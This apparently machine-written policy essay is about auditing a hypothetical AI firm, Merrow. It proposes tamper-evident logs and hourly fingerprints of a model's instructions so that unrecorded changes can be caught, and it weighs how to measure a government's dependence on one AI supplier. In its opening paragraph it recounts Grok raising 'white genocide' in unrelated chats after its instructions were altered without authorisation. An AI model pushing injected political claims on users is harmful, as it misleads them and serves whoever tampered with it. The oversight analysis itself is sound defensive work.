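The instructions in the first question include the text that Merrow puts in front of every conversation and its written guidelines for the model's behaviour. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, staff can sometimes change both in systems that a developer uses internally. Instructions can also be changed in public products. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that bypassed its review process, and started publishing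 them. Outsiders could then read the instructions but couldn't confirm that Grok was running the same version.

Merrow's auditor shouldn't limit the inquiry to unauthorised changes. Davidson accuses Musk of altering Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk likes. If that is true, the order came from the person with the most authority in the company. The auditor should test whether every change leaves a dated entry that names its author, that no executive can alter, and that an outsider can compare with the instructions in use.

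Merrow could meet this standard with ordinary technology. Every hour, its servers would compute a fingerprint of the current instructions, a short code that changes if even one word changes, and send it to a custodian outside the company. The auditor would compare the codes with the log, and a new code without a matching entry would reveal an unrecorded change. The custodian would never have to read the instructions. Forethought recommends a similar check on finished models, with copies of the fingerprint kept in several safe places. The auditor would still have to visit without warning to confirm that the codes come from the live system and not from a cleaned-up copy.

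Checking a random sample of changes would be much less reliable. Suppose the live system shows 2,000 changes in a year, three of which have no entry in the log. An auditor who looks up 60 of them at random has about a 91% chance of missing all three. Sampling might be good enough to find careless engineers, but not an executive who makes one deliberate change before an election. The auditor should also ask a few senior people to try to make an unrecorded change on a test copy, and fail Merrow if any of them succeeds.

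No such check appears to be compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models that companies use internally, but Kwon and Casper found no requirement for independent verification in either. The laws also don't define which changes to a system a company must disclose between its quarterly summaries. But Merrow would have a commercial reason to do more than the laws require. Davidson argues that a good AI product is one people can trust even if they think the company's staff are crooked, and a defence ministry would presumably pay more for such a product.

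The auditor can't tell from the log whether a recorded change was a good one. If the founder openly ordered the model to present Merrow's view of a tax bill more favourably, Merrow would still pass the audit. Deciding whether he had abused his position would take the kind of judgement that answering the second question requires throughout.

For the second question, the researchers could compare the time a ministry would need to replace Merrow's model with the notice Merrow must give before withdrawing it. That gap is a better measure of dependence on one company than how widely officials use AI. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, but an official who drafts letters with Merrow's model could switch to a rival's within days.

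Suppose the tax authority uses the model to detect fraud and its contract guarantees three months' notice. Merrow's team estimates that a replacement would take four months, because a rival's model does equally well on its tests. The ministry says 15 months, because it would have to retrain its staff and get new security approvals. The university says nine. The gap between the end of the notice period and the replacement is therefore one month by the team's estimate, 12 by the ministry's and six by the university's.

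These teams can disagree without any of them lying. Merrow has a reason to give a low figure when it fears a competition case, and a high one when it wants to impress investors. The ministry may exaggerate the problem to get money for a second supplier, or understate it because it signed the contract. A single team, however well protected, would have to choose one set of assumptions. With three reports, readers can see that most of the disagreement is about retraining and security approvals, and the legislature's auditors can check how long those took last time.

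The real case of Anthropic and the Pentagon is a rough comparison. The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products eight months after the designation. So even a military customer could manage without one of the leading models, but the department didn't say in its announcement what the change cost or which work suffered. A researcher would want to know both before concluding that the Pentagon had never depended on Anthropic.

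Leverage is harder to measure than dependence, partly because it works in both directions. If the government brings in only 3% of Merrow's revenue, Merrow could afford to lose the contract, but the same government may control its permits and its supply of chips. The researchers must also decide whether leverage means what Merrow could do or what it has done. In the Anthropic case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version of Claude, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts. The appeals court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If that counts as leverage, almost every AI supplier has leverage over its customers. A narrower definition would require evidence that a minister changed a policy because Merrow had threatened to leave, and the only evidence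 may be what two people remember of a meeting.

Merrow's team would still be useful, because only Merrow knows which features each ministry uses and how often. But the team shouldn't write the conclusion, and nobody at Merrow can decide how much dependence is too much for a country. The legislature might pay for a second supplier, require a year's notice in future contracts, or accept the dependence because the service is so much better. Merrow could offer a year's notice without waiting for a law, and if it refused, it should have to publish its reasons.
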